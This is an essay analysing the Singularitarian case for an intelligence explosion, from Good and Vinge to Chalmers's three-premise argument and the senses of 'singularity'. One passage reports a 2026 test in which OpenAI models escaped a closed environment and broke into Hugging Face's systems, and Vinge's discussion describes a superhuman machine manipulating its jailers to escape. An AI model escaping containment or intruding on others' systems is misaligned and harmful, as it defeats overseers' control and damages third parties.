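# The Singularitarian case for an intelligence explosion: whether its concepts hold together and what politics it carries

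## Who the Singularitarians are and what they claim

Singularitarianism is the view that artificial intelligence (AI) will probably bring about a technological singularity fairly soon, and that people should act now to make it turn out well. "Technological singularity" is a contested term. In its broadest use, it means a break in human history, caused by machine intelligence, after which familiar ways of living and of predicting the future would no longer work. The idea took shape among mathematicians and science-fiction writers in the second half of the twentieth century, and became the creed of a small movement around 2000. By 2026, leading figures at some of the largest AI companies were saying publicly that the singularity was close or had already begun.

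A Singularitarian accepts two claims:

- S1: A technological singularity is likely to happen soon.
- S2: People ought to take deliberate action so that this singularity benefits humanity, or at least does it no harm.

S1 is a forecast, while S2 is a claim about what people should do, and neither entails the other. S2 also makes a factual assumption, that people can still affect how things turn out, which someone who accepts S1 could deny. Someone who doubts S1 could still think that even a modest chance of so large an upheaval deserves preparation.

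### From an obituary to a forecast

The word "singularity" entered this discussion through a sentence in *John von Neumann* (1958), Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of his friend, the mathematician. Ulam recalled a conversation between them about the accelerating progress of technology, which he wrote gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". The sentence does not mention intelligent machines, and it directly follows von Neumann's worry that civilization might one day stop valuing abstract science.

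In a 1965 paper, the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and he called what would follow an "intelligence explosion." He thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, applied the word "singularity" to the idea of an intelligence explosion. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction traces this sense of the word back to his 1983 article in the magazine *Omni*. His essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), written for a symposium sponsored by NASA, gave the position much of its present form. It opens with the prediction that people will have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the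 human era will end shortly afterwards.

Vinge saw four routes to that point. Computers might "wake up" as superhuman minds. Large computer networks, together with their users, might do the same. People might become so closely connected to computers that they would themselves count as superhuman. Biologists might also improve the human intellect directly. The first three routes depend heavily on computer hardware, and Vinge based his forecast largely on its steady improvement over the previous decades. Because enthusiasts had already been promising intelligent machines for thirty years, he gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

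Vinge used a comparison with animals to explain why superhuman intelligence would be a break in history when earlier inventions were not. Animals can adapt and even invent, but often no faster than natural selection works. Humans can try things out in their heads first, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that could run such trials much faster still would be roughly as far beyond humans as humans are beyond other animals. They would also speed up progress, and Vinge saw no reason why that progress should not include making still more intelligent minds, at shorter and shorter intervals. He presented this as an analogy, and said he had only analogies to offer for what would come a month or two after the event.

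He did say how the runaway might fail to start. If single neurons compute far more than most people supposed, a human brain might have ten billion times the computing power of 1992 hardware. In that case, he thought, engineers would be unable to automate increasingly complex chip design, and performance would level off in the early 2000s.

The essay contains both of the claims that define Singularitarianism, but they are hard to reconcile. Vinge thought that if the singularity could happen, it would, because each advance in automation brought such a large economic, military and even artistic advantage that a country forbidding it would merely hand the advance to someone else. He also doubted that people could keep a superhuman machine locked up, since a machine that thinks a million times faster than its jailers would sooner or later offer "helpful advice" that let it escape. Yet he held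 that people could set the initial conditions, much as a small push can start an avalanche, though he admitted that nobody might know which push was the right one. He suggested putting more effort into Intelligence Amplification, meaning better interfaces and better teams of people and computers. He does not fully explain why competition that no law can resist should leave room for a well-chosen push, and every later version of S2 has to explain this too.

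### From believers to activists

Mark Plus coined the label "Singularitarian" in 1991 among the Extropians, a circle of libertarians and technological optimists who hoped to enhance human bodies and minds. At first it meant a person who believed in the concept of a singularity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young writer on AI in the same circle, wanted to use the word for a movement. In an account quoted on the Alignment Forum, he says he asked Plus for ownership of the word and Plus gave it to him.

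Yudkowsky then changed the term's meaning. In *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000), he defined a Singularitarian as someone who thought the creation of greater-than-human intelligence desirable and worked to bring it about. This definition requires much more than S2. A person who dreads the singularity but expects it and campaigns for strict controls on AI accepts both S1 and S2, but is not a Singularitarian by Yudkowsky's definition.

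In 2000 Yudkowsky also co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *The Plan to Singularity*, a strategy document he had written before the institute existed, set a target date of 2010 and added that 2005 would be better. Within a year of the founding, he had begun to doubt that a highly intelligent machine would automatically be benevolent. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) examined whether such a mind would help people or harm them, and how its designers might settle the matter in advance. He has since described everything he produced in 2002 or earlier, which includes the *Principles*, as "completely obsolete".

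The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a much larger public with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He had laid its foundation in an essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001), which starts from a feedback loop. Kurzweil argued that each stage of an evolutionary process, and he counts technology as one, yields more capable methods for producing the next. The rate of progress therefore grows exponentially, multiplying by a constant factor in each unit of time. As a process becomes more cost-effective, it also attracts more resources, so the exponential growth rate itself rises. Any particular method eventually reaches its limits, but Kurzweil held that a new one then takes over and the growth continues.

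Kurzweil's best evidence came from computing. He plotted the speed per thousand dollars of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers. Speed for a given cost had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, then every two years until 1966, and by 2001 it was doubling every year. The chips described by Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, were in his account only the fifth in a series of computing methods, and he expected the law to stop holding by 2019.

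He then generalized to technology as a whole. He wrote that the overall rate of progress was doubling every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. The figure follows if the first decade runs at twice the starting rate, the second at four times, and so on up to 1,024 times in the tenth, which adds up to 20,460 years' worth. The problem is the generalization, because an engineer can measure speed per dollar, but "the rate of progress" of all technology depends on which changes one counts and how much weight one gives to each.

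In the 2005 book Kurzweil put human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity around 2045. He understood the singularity as change so rapid that it would seem to today's humans to tear the fabric of history, though growth rates would remain finite. He also loosened the label again, applying it to anyone who understands the singularity and has reflected on what it means for their own life. Others have since applied it to anyone who predicts a singularity, according to *Singularitarianism*, an entry on the online forum LessWrong, which Yudkowsky founded. The entry also mentions Yudkowsky's suggestion, perhaps a joke, that the original activists rename themselves the "Elder Singularitarians".

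"Soon" has meant a wide range of dates. The twentieth century ended without the ultraintelligent machine Good expected, and the prediction for 2010 also failed. Vinge's range runs to 2030, and Kurzweil's date is later still. The early misses are a reason to distrust confident dates, but they do not show that the later dates are wrong, because those rest on different evidence.

### The systems now in question

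Vinge and Kurzweil wrote about machines that did not yet exist. People who argue over S1 today mostly have language models in mind. A language model is a program that has learned from a huge amount of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems, after which it can answer questions and write prose and computer code.

An AI agent is a language model with tools, such as a web browser or the ability to run programs, and permission to take many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) describes an example from July 2026. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, was testing two of its models in a closed environment. The models got out onto the open internet and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to look for material that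 might help them complete the test.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers use benchmarks to compare systems and to track progress from year to year. A high score shows that a system does well on those tasks, but people disagree about how much else it shows.

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, run and experiment on AI systems. It matters to S1 because even if an AI system produces an excellent idea for a better AI system, a person or an AI system still has to test it, and large tests need many chips.

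### Who holds the view now

Many more people accept the forecast than call themselves singularitarians, though a few still use the label. Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance* is by someone who prints "singularitarian" on his business card. His companion book, Transpolitica's *The Singularity Principles*, identifies the singularity with the emergence of artificial general intelligence (roughly, a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can) and the transformation of human life that goes with it. His main practical concern is how to make a good outcome more likely than a bad one, which is close to S2.

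The people who now attract the most attention for such views are building AI systems. In October 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok titled *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark 2026). He said the year had produced convincing evidence that a singularity was under way, and he quoted Vinge's essay in support. By "singularity" he meant that AI drastically speeds up science and technology, to the point where people struggle to keep up. His examples included long-standing mathematical problems for which AI systems had supplied core insights. He also said that sharing in the benefits would take foresight and restraint. The lecture therefore claims that S1 is already happening and includes a version of S2.

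Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has been less consistent about when the singularity arrives. In June 2025 he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that humanity was already "past the event horizon", the physicists' term for the boundary around a black hole from which nothing returns. In July 2026 he said on a podcast that "we're now, like, in the singularity", and ABC News quotes him as expecting it to be "hugely positive". Sanders (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* that by December he was placing humanity only "on the eve of the singularity". Since AI did not become less capable between July and December, he must have changed what he meant by the word.

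His view of what to do had also changed. In the December interview he was not very confident that people could start full recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI helps make AI that is better at making AI, without something going wrong for them. He wanted limits on how fast and how far it could go, which he said was a hard conclusion for a "natural-born tech accelerationist" to accept.

Neither Clark nor Altman calls himself a Singularitarian in these statements, and others have avoided the word "singularity" itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom devoted much of his 2014 book *Superintelligence* to the prospect of an intelligence explosion, but he set the word aside because he thought it had picked up too many confused meanings and utopian overtones. *The Singularity Prophets*, a 2020 essay in the magazine Current Affairs, nonetheless places him at the centre of "the singularity discourse".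 Bostrom is hard to label because he urged people to prepare but warned that many points in his own book were probably wrong, so he is a good deal firmer on S2 than on S1.

### Sense, truth and interests

Disputes about Singularitarianism often confuse three questions: whether the claim makes sense, whether it is true, and whose interests it serves. The *Current Affairs* essay moves freely between the last two. It expresses doubt that there is good evidence for an approaching explosion, and remarks in passing that computers were "nowhere near proficient" at writing articles for the magazine. It also complains that people who worry about superintelligent machines say little about who owns today's machines and who suffers from them, and asks "whose interests will they serve?" Language models have since made the remark about articles out of date, but this doesn't affect the complaint about ownership,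 which never depended on what computers could write in 2020.

If Altman stands to gain a great deal from investors believing that a singularity is near, that is a reason to check his claims carefully. He may still be right, since a company can profit from a true forecast as well as a false one.

We need to settle what "technological singularity" means before we can assess S1 or S2. If the term has no definite sense, S1 is neither true nor false, and people who follow S2 cannot know what to prepare for. If it has several senses, evidence for one may not be evidence for another. For example, Clark's accelerating science could be well under way in 2026 while the end of the human era that Vinge predicted remained as speculative as it was in 1993.

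## The argument for an intelligence explosion, premise by premise

In the most carefully built case for S1, "singularity" means an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of machines designs a more capable one. Good gave the first version in a single paragraph, and the philosopher David Chalmers formalized it forty-five years later. Vinge and Kurzweil relied on the record of ever-faster hardware, whereas Good and Chalmers ask what would follow if a machine were better than people at designing machines.

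### Good's paragraph

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The rest of his reasoning takes two sentences. Written out as steps, it runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine would far surpass every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
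3. So an ultraintelligent machine would far surpass every human at designing machines.
4. So it could design a machine better than itself.
5. So there would be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

The first step is a definition, the second is hard to deny, and the third follows from them. The fourth is reasonable if people designed the first machine, because a machine that can design better machines than people can is then able to design one better than itself. The problem is the move from the fourth step to the fifth. Good's definition compares the first machine with people, not with the second machine, so it doesn't guarantee that the second can also design a machine better than itself.

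To reach the fifth step, Good has to assume that a further improvement is always available, at least until machines are far beyond people. The third machine might be the best that can be designed, or it might be unable to design a better one. He also has to assume that the gains do not shrink too fast. If each gain were half the previous one, as in 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, the total would keep rising but never pass 2. Finally, each round has to be quick enough for the growth to count as an explosion. If every generation were 10 per cent better than the last but took twice as long to build, starting with one year, ten generations would take 1,023 years and produce a machine only about 2.6 times as good as the original.

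Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but he said little about any of these assumptions. He came closest in answering B. V. Bowden, who had remarked on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man when the usual method of making human brains was easier. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He did not explain how he arrived at that figure. He assumed that more money and equipment would produce more intelligence, which is a large part of what the argument needs to show.

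Good also recalled a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He did not think this was a great obstacle, since the machine could keep its job and gradually improve itself by acquiring new equipment.

In the paragraph's most famous line, Good calls the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Chalmers ends his quotation of the paragraph just before this condition. The condition doesn't affect whether an explosion would happen, but it contains the worry that later became S2.

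### Three levels and three premises

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, split the path from human-level machines to superintelligence into stages, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say where the argument went wrong. He defined three levels:

- AI is an artificial system that equals or exceeds an ordinary person in intelligence.
- AI+ exceeds even the cleverest human.
- AI++, or superintelligence, is above the cleverest human by at least as much as that human is above a mouse.

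His argument then has three premises, which he calls the equivalence, extension and amplification premises:

1. Before long, people will create AI.
2. Soon after AI exists, AI+ will exist too.
3. Soon after AI+ exists, AI++ will exist too.

He concludes that AI++ will exist before too long. He qualifies each premise and the conclusion with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems.

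Chalmers read "before long" as "within centuries" and "soon after" as "within decades". In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100. His conclusion is therefore much more cautious than S1. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2250 could accept the whole argument without being a Singularitarian.

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument in a New York talk before the paper came out, and attacked it in an essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He complained that Chalmers "consistently refused to define" AI, AI+ and AI++, and shifted the burden of proof by giving no positive reason for any premise. He also thought the argument depended on extrapolating from the growth of computing power. Richard Brown, a philosopher who heard the same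 talk, replied in *The Singularity, Again* that the argument did not use extrapolation.

The published paper supports Brown on extrapolation, since Chalmers writes that software is the bigger bottleneck and that hardware trends are a poor guide. It also supplies definitions and a separate argument for each premise. But part of Pigliucci's complaint still holds, because the definitions rank systems by intelligence without settling what intelligence is. Chalmers says only that he means intelligent behaviour, with or without understanding or consciousness, and he acknowledges assuming, for now, that a single measure applies to every system.

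Daniel Dennett made a similar point in a *Journal of Consciousness Studies* symposium of 26 articles on Chalmers's paper. His contribution, *The mystery of David Chalmers* (2012), is mostly about consciousness. According to Chalmers's *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Dennett's one concrete objection to the argument for an explosion is that any measure of intelligence that humans devise will be so human-centred that it distorts what it is meant to measure. Chalmers answered that such a measure would at least capture something people care about, so an explosion on that measure would still matter enormously. This answer supports the importance of the conclusion more than its truth, because the third premise could hold on one measure of intelligence and fail on another.

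### Reaching the human level and passing it

Chalmers's main argument for the equivalence premise is that people could copy a brain. A brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts interact according to laws. People will eventually be able to simulate those parts closely enough to reproduce roughly how a person behaves, and such a simulation would count as AI. Roger Penrose and Hubert Dreyfus had argued that no ordinary computer program could do what a brain does. Chalmers replied that the premise does not require an ordinary program, or even a computer. If brains use some unusual physical process, engineers could build a machine that uses it too.

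Chalmers's second argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers who have foresight ought to produce it much faster. In the symposium, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined a problem with this argument. Even if evolution hardly ever produced intelligence, anyone able to consider the question would live on a planet where it had, so our own existence would be poor evidence that intelligence is easy to produce. According to the guest editor's overview of the symposium, *Introduction* (Awret, 2012), Shulman and Bostrom thought they could largely save the argument with evidence that similar abilities have evolved more than once on Earth. Chalmers was sympathetic, but decided to give the argument from evolution only a secondary role.

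Chalmers supports the extension premise with what he calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because parents cannot have cleverer children just by getting better at reproducing. Most computer programs, by contrast, can be improved in many ways. If people create AI through programming, training on data or artificial evolution, he expects them to improve the method soon afterwards and so obtain AI+.

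The two premises do not fit together neatly. Chalmers's best argument that people will create AI is that they could copy a brain, but copying is not an extendible method, because a more accurate copy of an average brain is still an average brain. Chalmers recognizes this and answers that copied brains, running on fast hardware or in large groups, would help people find an extendible method. That may well be true, but it adds a step to the argument. Machine learning, which developers use to make today's language models, needs no such step. If human-level AI comes from machine learning, the brain-copying argument matters mainly as a reason to think that human-level AI is possible.

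The AI researcher Drew McDermott denied that any of these methods could be extended without limit. According to Awret, he also pointed out that hardware breakthroughs come unpredictably, not in a smooth sequence. Chalmers replied that the second premise needs only a small, finite extension, and that the third premise does not mention extendible methods. He is right about how the argument works, but "small" understates the extension needed, since the method has to take machines from the level of an ordinary person to above that of the cleverest human who has ever lived.

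Another objection is that humans are already close to the limit of possible intelligence. Chalmers thinks it would be an odd coincidence if evolution had recently reached that limit. In a conversation with Dennett, *Is Superintelligence Impossible?*, he described the hundred billion or so human minds that have existed as "just the tiniest corner" of the space of possible minds. This makes it hard to believe that no better mind is possible. It leaves open whether there is a route from human minds to better ones, with each step within reach of whoever has to take it.

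Selmer Bringsjord tried to show that there is no such route. He argued that an ordinary computer can never create a system able to compute things that no ordinary computer can, and that superintelligence would have to be such a system. Chalmers saw no reason to accept the second claim. If human brains compute nothing that an ordinary computer cannot, then mice, apes and Einstein all belong to the same computational class, yet they differ enormously in intelligence. Another system in that class could be more intelligent than Einstein by just as wide a margin.

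### The proportionality thesis

The amplification premise turns one improvement into an explosion. Let AI₁ be the first AI+, AI₀ its creator, and δ the gain in intelligence from AI₀ to AI₁. Chalmers argues that because AI₁ is better than AI₀ by δ, it can design systems that are better by δ than those AI₀ could design. So AI₁ can create AI₂, which is better than AI₁ by at least δ. AI₂ can create AI₃ in the same way, and enough such steps lead to AI++.

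The assumption behind this is what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. His paper also gives a formal version. Let G(x) be the intelligence of a system x, and let G′(x) be the intelligence of the most intelligent system that x is able to create. Then, for any two systems a and b of the relevant kind, if G(a) is greater than G(b),

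G′(a) / G′(b) ≥ G(a) / G(b).

If a is 10 per cent more intelligent than b, then the best system a can create is at least 10 per cent more intelligent than the best system b can create.

The thesis does not imply an explosion by itself. If every system could create others only 90 per cent as intelligent as itself, design ability would be exactly proportional to intelligence, but each generation would be less intelligent than the one before. Chalmers therefore needs a second condition, that people can create something more intelligent than they are. Given both conditions, if people can create a system 10 per cent more intelligent than themselves, that system can create one at least 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, and so on for as long as the thesis holds.

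Suppose that intelligence has a numerical scale and that the human designers score 100. If each generation scores 10 per cent higher than the last, the scores run 110, 121, 133.1 and so on. The eighth generation scores more than twice as high as the designers, and the forty-ninth scores more than a hundred times as high. Chalmers offers a hundred times the starting value as a possible threshold for superintelligence.

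Now suppose that each gain is half the one before. Chalmers himself uses this case to illustrate diminishing returns, with gains of 10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5. The scores run 110, 115.5, 118.4 and so on. Each machine is better than the last, but the scores never rise above a ceiling of about 121.4.

| Generation | Every gain is 10 per cent | Each gain is half the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
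| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 115.5 |
| 3 | 133.1 | 118.4 |
| 5 | 161.1 | 120.6 |
| 10 | 259.4 | 121.3 |
| 49 | 10,671.9 | 121.4 |

The two columns are identical after one generation, so someone who knew only that people had created the first AI+ could not tell which column later generations would follow.

There are also cases in between. If the gains are 10 per cent, then a half, a third and a quarter of that, and so on, the scores have no ceiling, yet they take more than 600 generations to double. A critic of the argument therefore needs to show only that the gains shrink quickly, not that intelligence has an upper limit. In a later paper that starts from Good's paragraph, Yudkowsky treats the problem as one about the growth rates of "cognitive reinvestment", that is, about how much further intelligence a mind gains by using its intelligence to improve itself.

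A defender does not have to show that the thesis holds forever. Chalmers notes that it can be limited to one kind of system, one size of gain and the number of generations needed to reach superintelligence, which is 49 in the first column. *The Singularity* (2012), a blog post by John Danaher, includes a similar limit in its definition of an intelligence explosion, in which each AI creates a better one "up to some limit of intelligence or resources".

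Chalmers offers much less support for the claim that the real world looks like the first column. He thinks that a 10 per cent gain would probably bring many intellectual breakthroughs, and so make the next gain larger than 10 per cent. His example is Alan Turing. He suggests that Turing was only a little better as a designer than the average person, yet Turing's work led to the computer, while the average person would have produced nothing important. This is one case from the very beginning of computing. As the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a critique by David Thorstad notes, evidence that proportionality has held at some times does not show that it holds at all times.

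The argument also depends on the choice of scale. Chalmers points out that for almost any measure on which it works there will be another, such as the logarithm of the first, on which it fails. If a score grows by the same factor at each step, its logarithm grows by a fixed amount, which is a shrinking percentage of the total. He therefore restricts the argument to measures that fit ordinary judgements of intelligence well enough for the conclusion to mean what it seems to mean. Ordinary judgements may be good enough to place Einstein above a mouse, but it is much less clear that they are precise enough to distinguish a gain of 10 per cent from a gain of 5 per cent.

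McDermott's main objection in the symposium was that a series of ever-smaller increases will reach a limit, as in the second column. Chalmers replied that McDermott had overlooked the definitions, which stipulate that each system in the sequence is better than its creator by at least δ, so the increases cannot dwindle to nothing. This reply successfully defends the argument's validity, but McDermott's doubt still applies to the premise that there will always be such a successor. If real gains shrink, then at some point no machine will be able to create a successor that is better by δ, and the premise is false.

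Chalmers's second defence was that machines could still be very fast and very numerous even if the quality of their thinking soon hit a ceiling. He imagined a being that does in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years. He wrote that if this being were not as far above people as people are above mice, it would be at least as far above people as people are above dogs. This is a serious point about what AI could do to the world, but it does not quite defend the original argument, because Chalmers had assumed at the start that extra speed alone does not count as extra intelligence.

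Chalmers suspected that the success of his case depended largely on proportionality, and he called it "a mild disappointment" that none of the commentators had concentrated on it. According to Awret, one of them, the AI researcher Igor Aleksander, did argue that increases in intelligence might bring diminishing returns in the ability to design. In his reply to Aleksander, Chalmers instead discusses how far off human-level AI is and whether designers would need a complete understanding of their own minds.

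A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences at Berkeley offered an argument that shows how much depends on the proportionality thesis. A superteacher is someone whom we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could train still better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone will believe this, although the reasoning has the same form as Good's. Chalmers suggests where it fails. We may not know how to train a superteacher, a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and the capacity of the human brain would bring diminishing returns in any case. A Singularitarian has to explain why designing AI is different. The obvious answer is that engineers can give an AI system more hardware and a new design, while a teacher has to work with the brains the pupils already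 have. This answers the third problem well, but it does not establish the proportionality thesis.

### An explosion without general intelligence

The argument so far assumes that intelligence is a single quantity, which many people doubt. According to Brown, the philosopher Ned Block suggested at a seminar on Chalmers's paper that human intelligence might be a disparate "bag of tricks" that would not explode. Chalmers had prepared for this objection by restating the argument without the word "intelligence".

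In the restated version, G can be any ability that makes systems with more of it proportionately better at creating systems with even more of it. Chalmers's example is programming skill. H is another ability that people care about, such as a particular kind of reasoning. The link between G and H has to be loose enough to be plausible but strong enough that a large increase in G always brings some increase in H. If people can create systems with more G than they have, then, absent defeaters, G will explode and H will rise with it.

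In this version of the argument, even a system that was worse than people at most tasks could start an intelligence explosion if it was good enough at improving itself, though Chalmers does not think it obvious that such systems exist.

The link between G and H can be indirect. Chalmers admits that a good designer is not especially likely to be happy, but it might be better at creating happy systems if it chose to. The same could be true of abilities in science or diplomacy. He says it is an open question how many valuable abilities would rise with G.

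Danaher concludes that the dispute over general intelligence is "a red herring", but Pigliucci mocked Chalmers's talk for relying entirely on an unspecified quantity G and an equally unspecified set of abilities linked to it. Danaher is right that the argument survives, because Chalmers can show that an explosion follows from his premises without specifying G. Anyone who uses the argument to support a forecast does have to specify G, and then has to show that gains in this particular ability lead to further gains in it and in other abilities. If G is programming skill, the forecast is an explosion in programming skill, and predicting one in medicine or military strategy would require further evidence.

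### "Absent defeaters"

Pigliucci thought that this qualification emptied the argument of content, and paraphrased it as "X is true (unless something proves X not to be true)". But Chalmers's published definition of a defeater covers only things that stop an existing ability from being used. The complaint would be fair if the definition covered anything that prevented superintelligence. A nuclear war that wrecked the world's laboratories would be a defeater, since it would stop people from using an ability they had. Diminishing returns would not be one, because machines that cannot design better machines have no such ability to use. If progress petered out in peacetime while everyone was still trying, the argument would be wrong.

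Chalmers concedes in a footnote that a shortage of resources could count either as an unfavourable circumstance or as an inability to create better systems. Suppose that AI systems have excellent ideas for their successors but too few chips to test them. The argument survives its failed prediction if the shortage counts as an unfavourable circumstance, but is refuted if it counts as an inability. This is a likely way for an explosion to stall, so a Singularitarian should say in advance how they would classify it.

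Jesse Prinz objected in the symposium that a defeater is more or less certain. He borrowed Bostrom's simulation argument, on which beings like us are probably simulations run by a superintelligent civilization. If we are simulations, Prinz reasoned, our creators will probably destroy us before we build something that could threaten them. If we aren't, we may well destroy ourselves by ordinary means, such as disease, environmental damage or weapons. Chalmers replied that most simulations would probably run with nobody watching, much as scientists leave programs running overnight, and would pose little danger to those who ran them. He hardly argued about the ordinary catastrophes, writing "Perhaps so, perhaps not", and said he was content to conclude that there will be a singularity absent defeaters.

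Chalmers does not have to show that defeaters are unlikely, but a Singularitarian who argues from his conclusion to S1 does, because S1 is the claim that a singularity is likely. Chalmers thought the most probable defeaters were motivational: people might decide not to create AI+, or forbid it, or AI+ systems might see that creating successors was against their interests. When he put the first possibility to cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point, they agreed that the government would not try to prevent AI, because that would only make it more likely that a foreign power got there first. Vinge had described the same competitive pressure. Even if most AI+ systems were reluctant to create successors, a single one that badly wanted to create a better system might be enough, but only if it came first. Otherwise other AI+ systems might hold it back.

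The economist Robin Hanson objected that Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to be interesting. He argued that IQ scores have been rising by about three points a decade and culture keeps developing, so people might eventually reach the level of AI++ without any explosion. Chalmers calculated that three points a decade comes to 90 points in 300 years, which would produce something like AI+ at best. His claim that AI++ will arrive within centuries therefore goes beyond what the IQ trend would produce, but it is much weaker than a claim that AI++ will arrive soon. A Singularitarian who expects superintelligence within a decade or two needs evidence about speed that Chalmers did not try to give.

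S2 requires less. In his reply to the symposium, Chalmers wrote that if there is even a 1 per cent chance of a singularity in the next century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it now.

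## What the word "singularity" means

If Chalmers's argument works, it supports a prediction of superintelligence, whereas S1 predicts a singularity. Whether the two are the same depends on what "singularity" means, and Chalmers listed three uses. In a loose sense, a singularity is any period of technological change so rapid that nobody can predict its consequences. In a very strict sense, it is a point at which speed and intelligence become infinite. Chalmers adopted a moderate sense, in which a singularity is Good's intelligence explosion, whether or not anything becomes infinite.

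Recent writers have not settled on any one of these meanings. Harillo Pla (2026), in *Technological Singularity*, uses the word for a scenario in which AI becomes uncontrollable, which could happen without an intelligence explosion. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 458*, wonders how to come to terms with "living through the singularity", so for him it is a period. *Three AI Futures*, in Communications of the ACM, credits Kurzweil with predicting an "event horizon", which is closer to Vinge's idea than to Kurzweil's exponential curves.

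### Infinity, horizons, acceleration and explosions

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops being well-behaved. The standard example is 1/x at zero. The function equals 10 when x is 0.1 and 1,000 when x is 0.001, and it grows past every finite number as x shrinks towards zero. At zero it has no value, because division by zero is undefined.

The technological counterpart is what Chalmers calls a speed explosion, an idea he traces to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that computer designers double the speed of computers with every two years of work, and that the designers are programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, infinitely many doublings would fit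 into four years. Chalmers thought this process would truly deserve the name "singularity", but that the laws of physics rule it out.

A second sense is a horizon beyond which prediction fails. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* finds an older version of this idea in the nineteenth-century physicist James Clerk Maxwell. Maxwell wrote of a rock that frost has loosened, balanced at a "singular point" on a mountainside, where an imperceptible push decides which valley it falls into. Nobody can predict where the rock will land because the outcome depends on differences too small to notice. Vinge instead expected prediction to fail because people cannot foresee what minds far better than theirs will do. Maxwell's version fits S2 better because a small push at the right moment could make a great difference, whereas on Vinge's version the people pushing may have no idea what their push will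 do.

The other two senses are accelerating change, which is Kurzweil's subject, and the intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky (2007) described these two and the horizon as three schools of thought, and distinguished a core claim from a strong claim in each.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up | Change follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date new technologies fairly precisely |
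| Event horizon | Minds better than human ones will make the future stranger than most science fiction | Only someone at least as intelligent as those minds could predict what they will do |
| Intelligence explosion | Minds that can improve minds close a feedback loop | Each improvement sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, until progress hits physical limits |

Yudkowsky pointed out that the three schools' core claims support one another but their strong claims tend to conflict, and he complained that people mash the schools together into "Singularity paste". For example, extending Moore's law past the arrival of superhuman AI to describe the year 2099 contradicts the strong event-horizon claim, which rules out such predictions. It also contradicts the strong explosion claim, because progress should run much faster than the old curve once superhuman minds are designing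 the chips.

Vinge's 1993 essay combines all three ideas into a coherent story, but someone could accept any one of them and reject the others.

### Why an exponential has no singular point

The sharpest conflict is between accelerating change and the mathematical sense. A quantity that doubles every ten years is always twice as large as it was ten years earlier and half as large as it will be ten years later, so no date stands out. On an ordinary graph, the curve seems to stay flat for a long time and then shoot upwards at what Kurzweil calls the "knee of the curve". But the position of the knee depends on how the graph is drawn. If the graph is extended by thirty years and shrunk to fit the same page, the old knee flattens out and a new one appears at a later date.

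*The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay by the technology writer Kevin Kelly in The Technium, concludes that a singularity on an exponential curve is an illusion. Kelly argued that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn Kurzweil's chart in 1800 and found the singularity happening then. When Kelly reposted the essay in 2026, a reader objected that the argument works for smooth curves but misses phase transitions, in which the rules change suddenly although the underlying quantity changes smoothly, as when steadily cooling water freezes at a particular temperature. Kelly agreed that he had conflated two ideas, and said that a phase transition could come "any day now". His argument therefore counts against looking for the singularity in the shape of an exponential, but not against expecting a particular event, such as machines taking over the design of machines.

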